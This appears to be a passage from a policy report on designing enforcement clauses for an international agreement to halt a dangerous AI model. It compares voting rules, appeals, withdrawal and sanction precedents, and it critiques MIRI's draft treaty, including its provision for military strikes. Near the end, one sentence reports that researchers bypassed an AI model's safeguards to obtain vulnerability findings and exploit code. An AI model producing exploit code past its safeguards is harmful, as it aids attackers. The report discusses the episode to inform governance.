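The OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights on 21 April 2021, the first such suspension since the organisation began in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Members should decide by consensus if they can. According to Syria Direct, Syria's allies made that impossible, so the question went to a vote that needed a two-thirds majority. The result was 87 in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions (DW).

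The motion needed a two-thirds majority and passed only because abstentions did not count. Of the 102 states that voted for or against, 85% were in favour. Counting the 34 abstentions would have lowered the share to 64%, and the motion would have failed. Drafters have to say whether two thirds means two thirds of the votes cast, of the members present or of all members.

Two-thirds voting overcame the allies' opposition, but the suspension came four years after the attacks and more than a year after the investigators had attributed them to Syria. The penalty was also mild. Syria lost its votes, its right to stand for election to the Executive Council and its right to hold office, but the suspension did not destroy any weapons. According to a UN meeting summary, Russia later complained at the Security Council that the vote had violated a longstanding practice of consensus.

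#### Iran and the board majority

The IAEA's board has 35 members and can find a country in breach by a simple majority of votes cast. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance with its nuclear inspection agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding but could not block it.

The finding itself imposed no penalty on Iran. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports that Iran announced a new enrichment plant the same day. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. A further board resolution in November led Iran to cancel an agreement on resuming inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report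 uranium stocks* (2026) reports that Iran still had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites a year after the finding.

The attacks make it impossible to know what the finding would have achieved alone. But the board's rules also required another resolution to report the breach to the Security Council, which the board passed more than a year later by 23 votes to 3, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. With a similar delay, Developer A's model would be on sale long before any response. Under an AI agreement, the finding should trigger the response without a new vote.

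#### Trade retaliation

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules make the response to a breach nearly automatic. If a government loses a trade case and does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. Members must grant permission unless all of them, including the winner, agree to refuse it, so refusal hardly ever happens. Under the trade agreement that the WTO replaced in 1995, permission needed every member's consent, including the loser's, and members authorised retaliation only once in nearly half a century.

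This rule solves the problem of the final vote but doesn't prevent delays before it. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in 2004, and in 2019 it received permission to put tariffs on about $7.5 billion of European trade a year. A government that loses a case can also stop the dispute before the automatic vote by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

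The rule also gives great power to a single complainant, because its response stands even if everyone else objects. This can be tolerable in trade law because independent panels rule on the breach first, arbitrators limit the retaliation to the harm done, and only the winner retaliates. In an AI agreement, all the members would have to act, so one state could force nine others into a halt they opposed.

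#### Why a veto could not stop the snapback

In July 2015 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which ended UN sanctions on Iran as part of an agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and its allies wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. But Russia and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so either could have blocked new sanctions.

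The drafters therefore made the return of sanctions the default. Under the "snapback" procedure, if a participant in the nuclear agreement reported significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them off. A veto can only block a resolution, and Iran needed one to pass, so Russia's veto could not help it. Britain, France or the United States, however, could have vetoed any resolution protecting Iran.

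France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent the report on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions off, nine members voted against it and two abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also received only four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September, 31 days after the report.

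Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European governments had themselves broken the nuclear agreement and skipped its dispute procedure, and so had no right to use the snapback. In October, Iran, Russia and China told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired. The reversed vote determined which sanctions were formally in force but could not make a powerful state apply them. China buys most of the oil Iran exports, so its refusal weakens the sanctions considerably.

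The United States had tried and failed to start the snapback in August 2020, two years after it left the nuclear agreement. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. An AI agreement should list who can start the procedure and say whether a party that has given notice to leave still can.

### Eight votes against two

In the invented case, suppose that eight states want to find Developer A in breach, while the host state and one ally vote no.

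| Decision rule | Where it comes from | What it requires with ten states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Most regional fishing lists | All ten in favour | Fails |
| Unanimity without the accused | Article 7 of the EU Treaty | All nine others in favour | Fails, because the ally votes no |
| Two thirds | OPCW | Seven in favour | Passes |
| Simple majority | IAEA board | Six in favour | Passes |
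| The response stands unless all reject it | WTO retaliation | One state that will not reject it | Passes |
| The response takes effect unless a vote stops it | Resolution 2231 | One state to start it, and fewer than seven to stop it | Passes |

The last row assumes that the response stops only if at least seven of the ten states vote to stop it, and that no state has a veto.

A two-thirds threshold gives the host state reasonable protection, since it can block a finding with three allies but not with one. If two of the eight states that support the finding abstain instead, the result again depends on the denominator. Six votes are 75% of the eight cast, which passes, but 60% of the ten members, which fails. Counting only votes cast is better, because a state that wants to protect Developer A then has to do so openly. A minimum of perhaps five votes in favour would prevent a handful of states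 from deciding for everyone.

The other three developers should give evidence but not vote. They would gain customers from a halt on Developer A, and they might also fear being halted next. Either motive would give Developer A a reason to call the finding biased.

The best arrangement is probably a two-thirds vote on whether a breach has occurred, followed by a response that takes effect automatically unless seven states vote to stop it. The two-thirds requirement protects developers against a single hostile government. The automatic response prevents states from agreeing that there is a breach and then spending months discussing what to do. Because the host state could delay the council's meeting, a technical review's conclusion that there was a breach should become the finding if the council has not voted by day 18, and remain so until it votes.

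Some governments would refuse to join on these terms because they could lose a vote on one of their most valuable companies. Governments would accept a unanimity rule more readily, but it would not produce a halt in this case.

The eight states that win the vote also have less leverage over Developer A than their share of the votes suggests. Suppose the ally accounts for $1 billion of Developer A's $20 billion revenue. The eight states then control access to $5 billion, or 25%. If the host state and its ally ignored the finding, as Russia and China ignored the snapback, Developer A would keep three quarters of its market.

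### Appeals

A fast procedure will sometimes produce wrong decisions, and if it gives the developer no real appeal, national courts may refuse to enforce them. This happened to the UN's sanctions on people it associated with al-Qaeda. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list, and the EU froze his assets. Neither the committee nor the EU told him the evidence against him.

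In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had violated his rights to be heard and to effective judicial review. The court accepted that states had to carry out Security Council decisions, but held that EU measures must still respect fundamental rights. It left the freeze in place for up to three months to let the EU correct the procedure. The Commission then gave Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again. He won again, and in its final judgment in 2013 the court held that adequate evidence must support at least one of the stated reasons.

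If EU countries joined an AI agreement, their courts would probably apply the same reasoning to a developer. They could overturn a halt based on a secret test result, and the halt would then fail in markets that the members were counting on. The developer should therefore receive the reasons for the halt and the supporting evidence. If publishing the details of a failed test would help attackers, lawyers with security clearance could examine them and the developer could receive a summary.

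The Security Council also improved its own procedure in 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to come off the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State. Since 2011, anyone the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep the name on, or a member refers the case to the full Council. A reversed vote can therefore be used to protect the accused as well as to punish them. Kadi came off the UN list in October 2012 after applying to the Ombudsperson, nearly 11 years after he was listed.

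An AI developer could not wait that long. Even a normal Ombudsperson case takes about six months and can be extended. By then, a newer model might have replaced the one under review. A 60-day deadline is more realistic if the appeal judges check only that the procedure was fair and that the evidence supports the finding. They should not repeat the whole technical review.

The halt should stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise Developer A could appeal on day 19 and release its model on day 30. The agreement should name an outside official to appoint the judges if the members fail to, so that no state can disable the appeal body by blocking appointments, as the United States did at the WTO. If the appeal body cannot sit for some other reason, the developer needs another way to be heard. The agreement could then require the council to vote on the finding again after 60 days, with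 two thirds needed to keep it.

### What should end a halt

A strict condition for lifting a penalty may not last if circumstances change. In 2021 the OPCW's members decided that Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that the country had declared the facilities used in the 2017 attacks, declared all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolved every outstanding question about its original declaration.

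Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government began to cooperate, but the condition still wasn't met. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported in May that Syria had completed none of the three measures and that 19 of 26 outstanding issues remained open. Inspectors, with help from the Syrian authorities, had just found dozens of undeclared munitions.

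OPCW members had already changed the test for restoring Syria's rights. In *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025), they let the Executive Council restore those rights "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, citing a significant change in circumstances (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Abdulghany stresses in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria's obligations and the inspections continue.

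This was a reasonable way to decide about votes and offices, since restoring them did not release any chemical weapons, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to release a dangerous model. An AI agreement should set separate conditions for restoring a developer's privileges and for releasing its model. A developer that replaces its management and cooperates could regain its seat at meetings, but its model should stay off the market until an evaluator confirms the fix.

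The EU's Article 7 procedure against Hungary is an example of a political body deciding whether to lift a measure. Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as prime minister in May 2026, and his government had changed more than 100 laws by November. The European Parliament now has to decide whether to withdraw the procedure, with a vote expected in December, according to tportal. Withdrawal needs votes from two thirds of members, or 480 of 719.

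Parliament's lead member on the case, Tineke Strik, has a checklist of criteria, but many of her colleagues had taken positions without it. Magyar's party belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), which called for an end to the procedure in the EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*. Groups further to the right always opposed the procedure and would probably vote to end it whatever Hungary had done. The EPP and these groups together have about 380 votes, roughly 100 too few to end it. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) describes the Social Democrats, Greens and Left as more cautious. Party alliances therefore affect the outcome as well as Hungary's reforms, and commercial interests could have a similar effect in an AI agreement.

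#### Conditions for relaxing a limit

Finke examines the related question of when states should relax a limit on the computing power used to train AI. Finke judges possible conditions for doing so by four criteria: whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can verify them, whether they leave states enough control over their own affairs, and whether similar conditions have worked before. Finke gives the most weight to tracking the risk. No condition does well on all four criteria.

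A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it has little connection to the danger, and developers could spend the time preparing to race when the limit ends. A period without AI incidents is also easy to verify, but somebody who wants the limit to stay could cause an incident. This condition would be even weaker for Developer A, because an unused model will not cause incidents. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks the risk best, but it is harder to measure and has almost no precedent.

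Finke describes a recent robustness trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but none found an attack that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such attacks within five days. An evaluator who relied on the closed test could have lifted a halt too soon. Developer A's model should pass an open challenge as well as a closed test, and then go to a small group of customers before general release.

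Finke recommends a five-year term for a treaty that limits AI development in general, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they can extend the treaty by two years or let it expire. Postponing the conditions makes sense when nobody knows yet what would make advanced AI safe. A halt on one model is a smaller problem, so the council can write the conditions into the finding itself, and Developer A would then know on day 18 what it had to fix.

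The halt would end 14 days after an evaluator confirmed that each condition had been met, unless seven states objected with reasons. This would prevent rival governments from prolonging the halt simply by not holding a meeting. The council should also be able to replace a condition that has become impossible or pointless, but only by a two-thirds vote and with published advice from the evaluator.

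### Leaving while in breach

A developer or host state that expects to be found in breach may try to leave the agreement. North Korea did this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1993, the IAEA found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement. North Korea revived its withdrawal notice in 2003, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution against it, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

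The other parties never settled whether North Korea had left the treaty. According to Finke, many of them do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still lists North Korea as violating the treaty. They can therefore still argue that North Korea is legally bound, though in practice it behaves as an outsider.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a better clause. A state that is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. An AI agreement could similarly delay a party's withdrawal while a procedure against it is open or a halt against it is in force. The deadlines for the finding and the appeal would stop the other members from prolonging a procedure indefinitely to keep a party from leaving.

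Finke recommends four months' notice for states that withdraw because of extraordinary events. The main worry is that an outsider might build enough computing capacity to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites have longer notice periods, but four months would still keep the host state bound past Developer A's release date.

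A longer notice period would be safer when the parties are developers, who could otherwise give notice as soon as a model began to look dangerous in training, months before its first formal test. States are likely to insist on a shorter period so that they can react if an outsider gets ahead.

The clause should also cover parties that stop complying without formally leaving. Russia "suspended" its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and accused the United States of non-compliance. If Developer A could suspend its membership by accusing a rival of cheating, it would have no need to withdraw. The agreement should treat a suspension as notice of withdrawal, with the same waiting period and duties until that period ends.

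## What each state must do after a finding

On day 18 of the invented case, the council finds Developer A in breach. The response clause determines what each of the ten states must do and how much it may decide for itself. Older agreements on defence, coups, hijacking and nuclear trade give states anything from almost complete freedom to almost none, and governments have had to act on each one described below.

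| Clause | Operative words | What each state still decides |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 5 | "such action as it deems necessary" | What to do, and how much |
| EU Treaty, Article 42(7) | "aid and assistance by all the means in their power" | The kind of help |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines | suppliers "should agree on an appropriate response" | Whether to suspend supply |
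| Inter-American Democratic Charter, Article 21 | "The suspension shall take effect immediately" | Everything outside the organisation's own meetings |
| ECOWAS democracy protocol | ECOWAS "may impose sanctions" | Very little, once the heads of state have decided |
| Rio Treaty, Article 20 | decisions "shall be binding" | Whether to use armed force |
| Bonn Declaration on hijacking | "shall take immediate action to cease all flights" | Nothing according to the words, but they are not legally binding |

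### Defence clauses

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one NATO member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them, and each must help. The Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained* notes that this help has taken different forms. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, points out that an ally could vote to invoke the article and then offer only rhetorical support.

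The clause still led allies to help the United States after al-Qaeda attacked the country in September 2001. The next day, NATO (2001) repeated that each ally would take the action it deemed necessary. On 4 October the allies agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested (NATO, 2001), including sharing more intelligence and increasing security at American facilities on allied territory. NATO aircraft also helped patrol American skies for seven months.

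The United States got this help partly because it asked for specific things, most of them easy for allies to grant. It fought the first months of the war in Afghanistan under its own command, with allies it had chosen. An AI council could likewise send each member a list of requests on the day of a finding. But Developer A's host state could decline every request, and under a clause like Article 5 nobody could easily show that it had broken its commitment.

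The EU's clause has stronger wording, requiring members to help by "all the means in their power". France invoked it on 17 November 2015, four days after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. Every other member government promised support, but no EU body decided what each should contribute, so France negotiated with them one at a time. Germany sent reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate to the campaign against Islamic State. Britain extended its air strikes from Iraq to Syria, which its government had already wanted to do. The outcome looked much like NATO's because the clause demands a great deal of effort but doesn't assign anyone a task.

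Under the Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance of 1947, usually called the Rio Treaty, the members' foreign ministers can decide by a two-thirds vote to break diplomatic relations, stop trade or cut transport links. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, but no state has to use armed force without its consent.

In July 1964 the members voted 15 to 4 to break relations with Cuba and stop most trade with it, because Cuba had sent arms to guerrillas in Venezuela. Bolivia, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay voted no, but by September all of them except Mexico, which refused, had broken relations. American pressure may have mattered as much as the treaty, but this is the clearest case under any of these clauses of governments carrying out a vote they had lost.

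By 1974 several members had defied the decision and restored relations with Cuba. That November, a proposal to lift the measures won 12 votes, two short of the required two thirds. In 1975 the members agreed to let each state decide for itself whether to keep them. A binding response needs a workable procedure for ending it, or members will stop complying one by one.

### Regional clauses against coups

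The Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001 lets the Organization of American States (OAS) suspend a member after a coup. Soldiers in Honduras seized President Manuel Zelaya on 28 June 2009 and flew him to Costa Rica. The OAS gave the new government 72 hours to restore him, then suspended Honduras on 4 July with no votes against.

The suspension was quick and unanimous partly because it kept Honduras out of OAS meetings without requiring other members to stop trade or aid. Some did more voluntarily, and three neighbouring countries had already halted overland trade for 48 hours. The coup government stayed in power until an elected president replaced it in January 2010, and Zelaya did not return to office. A clause that only removed Developer A from the council's meetings would probably be just as easy to apply, but the model would still go on sale.

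The West African bloc ECOWAS went much further against Niger. Soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. Four days later, the bloc's heads of state closed their borders with Niger, banned commercial flights, suspended trade and financial transactions, and froze the state's assets in regional central banks. They gave the soldiers one week to restore Bazoum and threatened to use force otherwise. Nigeria also cut off the electricity exports that supplied most of Niger's power.

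The soldiers stayed in power, and the week passed without an invasion. Mali and Burkina Faso, which also had military governments, refused to apply the sanctions and promised to help defend Niger. In January 2024 all three countries announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, citing the sanctions as one reason. The bloc lifted most of the sanctions a month later, but the three countries still left in January 2025, when their one-year notice period ended.

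The sanctions were not the only cause, since the three governments also complained that the bloc had given them too little help against jihadist groups. But ECOWAS had made two avoidable mistakes. It imposed nearly every economic measure at once, which left force as the only next step, and its members were not prepared to use force. It also asked much more of some members than of others. Much of landlocked Niger's trade passes through the port of Cotonou in Benin, so Benin lost business by complying, and the decision offered it no compensation.

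### Cutting air links and nuclear supply

The Bonn Declaration of 1978 more closely resembles a halt on an AI model, because a few governments promised to withhold access to a market they dominated. The Group of Seven (Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United States and West Germany) agreed to end air links with any country that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers or to return a hijacked aircraft. The seven accounted for roughly 70% of airline passengers in the non-communist world, according to Blumenau's archival history, *The Group of 7 and International Terrorism* (2016).

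The Hague Convention of 1970 already obliged many states to extradite or prosecute hijackers. The Declaration added a response to states that failed to do so, as a British minister explained in Hansard's *HC Deb 14 December 1981 vol 15 c46W* (1981). Published copies differ on the most important word in its otherwise very strict wording. In the G7 Information Centre's *Statement on Air-Hijacking* (1978), the governments resolve that they "shall" act, while The American Presidency Project's *Bonn Economic Summit Conference Joint Statement on International Terrorism* (1978) has "should".

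British officials soon found that the text left a lot undecided. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Questions Arising out of the Bonn Statement on Air Hijacking* (1978) asked whether governments would act individually or together, and whether a country that merely refuelled a hijacked plane would lose its flights. It also asked what to do about a country that prosecuted a hijacker but imposed "an absurdly small sentence". Officials wanted the seven to consult before acting, but worried that consultation could give one country a veto.

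The biggest obstacle was domestic and treaty law. France argued that governments would have to amend their bilateral air agreements before they could lawfully stop flights, and also feared losses for its airline. West Germany's foreign ministry calculated that full implementation would require changing 80 treaties and take at least eight years. Blumenau found that by mid-1979 the seven had stopped seeking new supporters. Only 14 other countries had publicly promised to adhere, of which only Iceland and Portugal were European.

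The seven first used the Declaration against Afghanistan, whose government had sheltered the hijackers of a Pakistani airliner in March 1981. That July, according to the Reagan Library (1981), they proposed to suspend all flights unless Afghanistan met its obligations immediately. Air links with Afghanistan were commercially trivial, as Blumenau points out, and the measure embarrassed the Soviet Union, which had troops there. Even so, Britain, France and West Germany's air agreements required a year's notice, so the "immediate action" took until late 1982.

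A threat worked faster against South Africa. In November 1981, mercenaries fleeing a failed coup in the Seychelles hijacked an Indian airliner to Durban. South Africa at first released most of them, but put them on trial after the United States and the Seychelles threatened to invoke the Declaration. The seven had little to lose in either case, however, so we can't tell from these cases whether they would have cut links with a major trading partner.

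Drafters of an AI agreement should take the German estimate seriously. Before it joins, a state that promises to bar a developer within five days needs to have a law that allows this and should check whether its trade agreements prevent it, or it will not discover the problem until day 19.

The nuclear rule is worded more weakly from the start. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates its members' exports of nuclear material, reactors and the equipment for making fuel. If a buyer appears to have broken its promises, suppliers should consult and agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear supplies. NonPro Archive's *Pages 41-47 from FCO 177-1349* (2023) also mentions consultation and an appropriate response in its summary of diplomatic papers on the group's Guidelines. The group decides by consensus, and each government makes its own export decisions.

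This left Russia free to continue supplying Iran. The IAEA had already found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, but Russia kept building the reactor at Bushehr and delivered the first fuel in December 2007. The UN Security Council had exempted reactors of that type from its sanctions, so Russia did not violate them.

The nuclear Guidelines (IAEA, *INFCIRC/254/Rev.9/Part.1*, 2007) contain two useful supporting rules. First, while the suppliers consult, none should undermine measures that another may take. Second, if the IAEA can no longer apply its safeguards and the buyer rejects other checks, the buyer should let the supplier take the goods back. The first rule is more useful for AI, because even a state that refuses to bar Developer A might promise not to offer it cheap data centres to replace those the developer loses elsewhere.

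### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In November 2025, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published the fullest draft of an AI enforcement treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, move large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

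Two institutions would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy and decide by consensus. A technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections, and its director could change a technical limit for 30 days in an emergency. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a co-author's talk on an earlier version, described an international agency modelled on the nuclear one. The published draft keeps a technical agency but puts it under the two governments. Other parties to the agreement may join the Council's debates if it selects them, but they cannot vote until it makes them Council members.

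A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council orders an inspection, the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. When the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" to stop the work.

The mildest responses are trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The most severe are cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states should try the milder measures first. A state that uses force must publicly declare its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Council reviews the action.

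Almost every enforcement step in the draft is optional. A party "may" take protective action if it has credible evidence of a prohibited project, and the Council can "call for" sanctions, but no member has to impose any. Members must prevent dangerous work at home, help or at least not impede reasonable measures by others, and not retaliate against a permitted action. The draft gives each state about as much freedom in responding to a breach as NATO's Article 5 gives allies in responding to an armed attack.

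The Council's consensus rule would also let the United States or China block a finding against its own developer, as Russia blocked the listing of its fishing vessel. Either country could use the same rule to block condemnation of a strike it had carried out.

#### Objections to the use of force

The legal objection is that the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. But training an AI model is not an armed attack, and the draft allows action well before anyone has completed a dangerous system. Members could promise not to retaliate against one another, but a non-member could treat a strike on its data centres as aggression.

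A strike based on mistaken intelligence could also start a war, possibly with a nuclear power. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 rested largely on claims about weapons that inspectors never found. The evidence for a strike over AI would often be uncertain too, because it is hard to verify what chips are computing.

The draft responds that states can already use force if they feel threatened enough, whatever a treaty says. It argues that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to write limits on it. Its precedents include the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. It concedes that precedents show only that governments can do something, not that it will work. Iran is an awkward example because it kept inspectors out of the bombed sites after the strikes.

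Readers' views on using force will depend mainly on how likely they think a catastrophe is. The authors argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies drastic measures, and if the chance is that high, some risk of war could be worth accepting. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 should find the threat of strikes more dangerous than the AI project. States that join a commitment on releasing models that fail a test don't have to settle this, because they can start with orders, market bans and exclusion. Including force would probably drive away the smaller states and nearly all the companies.

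### Choosing how much to fix in advance

An agreement is easier to sign if each state can choose its own response, and each government can then do what it is good at. But each can also wait for the others to act, and a developer that expects weak action has less reason to postpone its release. The Rio Treaty suggests a sensible middle course, which is to set a minimum that every member owes and let each state decide whether to do more. For AI, the minimum should be something each state can do on its own territory under existing law, such as banning the sale of the model.

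Equal duties can burden states very unequally, as Benin found. The parties could divide the work instead. The host state would order the halt, states with large markets would bar the developer from selling there, states that make chips or host data centres would deal with its suppliers, and small states would contribute inspectors or evidence. This division uses each state's leverage, but it is fragile, because one missing contribution can leave a gap that no other state has promised to fill. It is safer to give every state the same minimum duties and add extra duties for a few named states.

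Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council, who hold the votes, also pay the system's regular budget. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that monitoring non-members costs most at the beginning, when there are many of them and few members to share the work, and that this could deter small countries from joining. It wants the founding powers to carry much of the early burden and wealthier members to share costs with poorer ones.

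An AI agreement should impose the whole halt on the model at once and increase the measures against the company in stages. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that long-lasting groups which shared fisheries, forests or irrigation usually punished a first offence lightly and later ones more heavily. This keeps an honest mistake from ending someone's cooperation. The halt can't be gradual, however, because nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, whereas a farmer who takes too much water can take less later. Each stage of the measures against the company needs a date or an event that starts it, or members will spend the time negotiating whether to escalate.

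Compensation is the easiest choice for drafters to postpone. Under the UN Charter, a state that suffers special economic problems from carrying out sanctions may consult the Security Council. After the 1990 sanctions on Iraq, 21 states did so, but this did not entitle them to any money. The main relief came from a separate US-organised group of donors, and most of it went to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, the states that mattered most to the military campaign.

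Suppose that barring Developer A costs the eight states that voted for the finding $800 million in the first year. One of them hosts the developer's largest foreign data centre and loses $450 million, while the other seven lose $50 million each. The average loss is $100 million. If a fund repays half of any loss above the average, the hardest-hit state receives half of $350 million, or $175 million, and its net loss falls to $275 million. The other seven pay $25 million each into the fund, which raises each state's loss to $75 million. The hardest-hit state has less reason to defect, but it still loses the most, so it still has a reason to keep its costs down.

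The fund should pay only members that have carried out the response, and only for losses they can document. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, industrial countries have similarly paid into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. A fund for AI would need more money. Scher puts the market for one group of these chemicals at around $10 billion when governments signed the Protocol, and contrasts it with the $4 trillion value of the chipmaker Nvidia's shares. Annual sales and share values measure different things, so the ratio means little, but AI clearly involves far more money.

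### A loose clause and a strict one

A loose clause could follow NATO's wording:

> After a finding, each member must help halt the model by taking whatever action it considers appropriate. It must report that action to the council within ten days.

A strict clause has to say who does what, and when:

Within five days of a finding, the host state must order the developer not to release the model, and every member must prohibit the model's sale and use in its territory. If the developer releases the model during the halt, every member must, within two days, bar the developer and its affiliates from selling AI services in its territory, though a member may exempt existing services that hospitals need for up to 90 days. A member may take further lawful measures short of force, and no member may help the developer replace what it loses under these measures. The fund must compensate members under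 the scale in the annex. These measures end when the halt ends.

The eight states that voted for the finding account for $5 billion of Developer A's $20 billion revenue. Suppose the failed model would add $3 billion a year, spread across the company's markets in the same proportions.

Under the loose clause, all ten states report some action by day 28, so each can claim to have complied. The host state has written Developer A a letter, and its ally has commissioned a study. Of the other eight states, three that together account for $2 billion of revenue warn that they will bar Developer A if it releases the model. Two keep the model out of government offices, and the last three issue statements. Developer A releases the model on day 30. After a year, it has lost the $2 billion but earned 90% of the model's $3 billion, or $2.7 billion, which leaves it $0.7 billion better off.

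The strict clause requires the host state to order a halt by day 23. If it does, Developer A can release the model only by breaking its own country's law, and the case is probably over. If the host state and its ally both refuse, they are in open breach, and the other eight ban the model on day 23. This ban is not enough by itself, because Developer A could still sell the model to the remaining 75% of its market and earn $2.25 billion.

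Paragraph 2 changes the company's calculation by putting its existing business at risk. If Developer A releases on day 30, the eight states bar it from their markets by day 32. After a year, it has lost $5 billion and gained $2.25 billion, a net loss of $2.75 billion.

Release loses money only if the states that bar Developer A account for enough of its revenue. Let *x* be their share. Release costs the company 20*x* and earns it 3(1 − *x*), in billions of dollars. The two are equal when *x* is 3/23, or about 13%, which is $2.6 billion of existing revenue. The three states that acted under the loose clause accounted for only $2 billion. Under the strict clause, release would still lose money if states with almost half of the eight's $5 billion failed to act.

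These sums cover only one year. If Developer A expected another $3 billion from reaching the market first, release would be profitable even if all eight states acted against it. The strict clause would then have made release less attractive, but only the host state's order could have prevented it.

The strict clause is also harsher on a developer that has done nothing wrong, though less so than it may appear, because paragraph 2 never applies to a company that obeys the halt. If the appeal succeeds on day 78, 60 days after the finding, Developer A will have released its model 48 days late and lost about $395 million in sales. The agreement could extend the members' joint promise of compensation to cover this loss.

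The harder problem is getting a host state to sign. A government with a leading developer could prefer the loose clause for the same reason it failed here. The other nine governments could accept the whole clause and offer the host a version that binds it only to paragraph 3's ban on helping the developer. If all nine acted, they would put $6 billion of revenue at risk instead of $5 billion, but no government would order Developer A to keep the model off its home market.

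## Measures that can stop an AI model

The strict clause relies on an order from the host state and market bans by the other members. Governments can also cut a developer off from cloud hosting or new chips. One day they may be able to use hardware that runs only with several parties' consent.

| Measure | Who holds the power | How fast it works | What it leaves running | Whom else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
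| Order to the developer | The host state | Hours, if the developer obeys | Copies outside the developer's control, and internal use unless the order covers it | Customers everywhere, including in states that had no say |
| Removal from a market | Each state, in its own territory | Days for a national block, months for an EU-wide ban | The model everywhere else | Local customers |
| Refusal of cloud hosting | Cloud companies and the states that regulate them | Hours to days | Models in the developer's own data centres | Users of the developer's other models, if the whole account closes |
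| Suspension of chip supply or export licences | States that make chips or chipmaking machines | Months to years | Everything on chips already delivered | Chipmakers, and others who rent the same chips |
| Hardware needing several parties' consent | Whoever holds the keys | When the current permit expires | Models on ordinary chips | Every other user of the locked chips |

### An order from the host state

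The United States stopped two models within hours in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June.

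The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models unless the company obtained a licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone worldwide.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the halt did very little to hinder attackers, because they could have used other models.

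#### The legal basis

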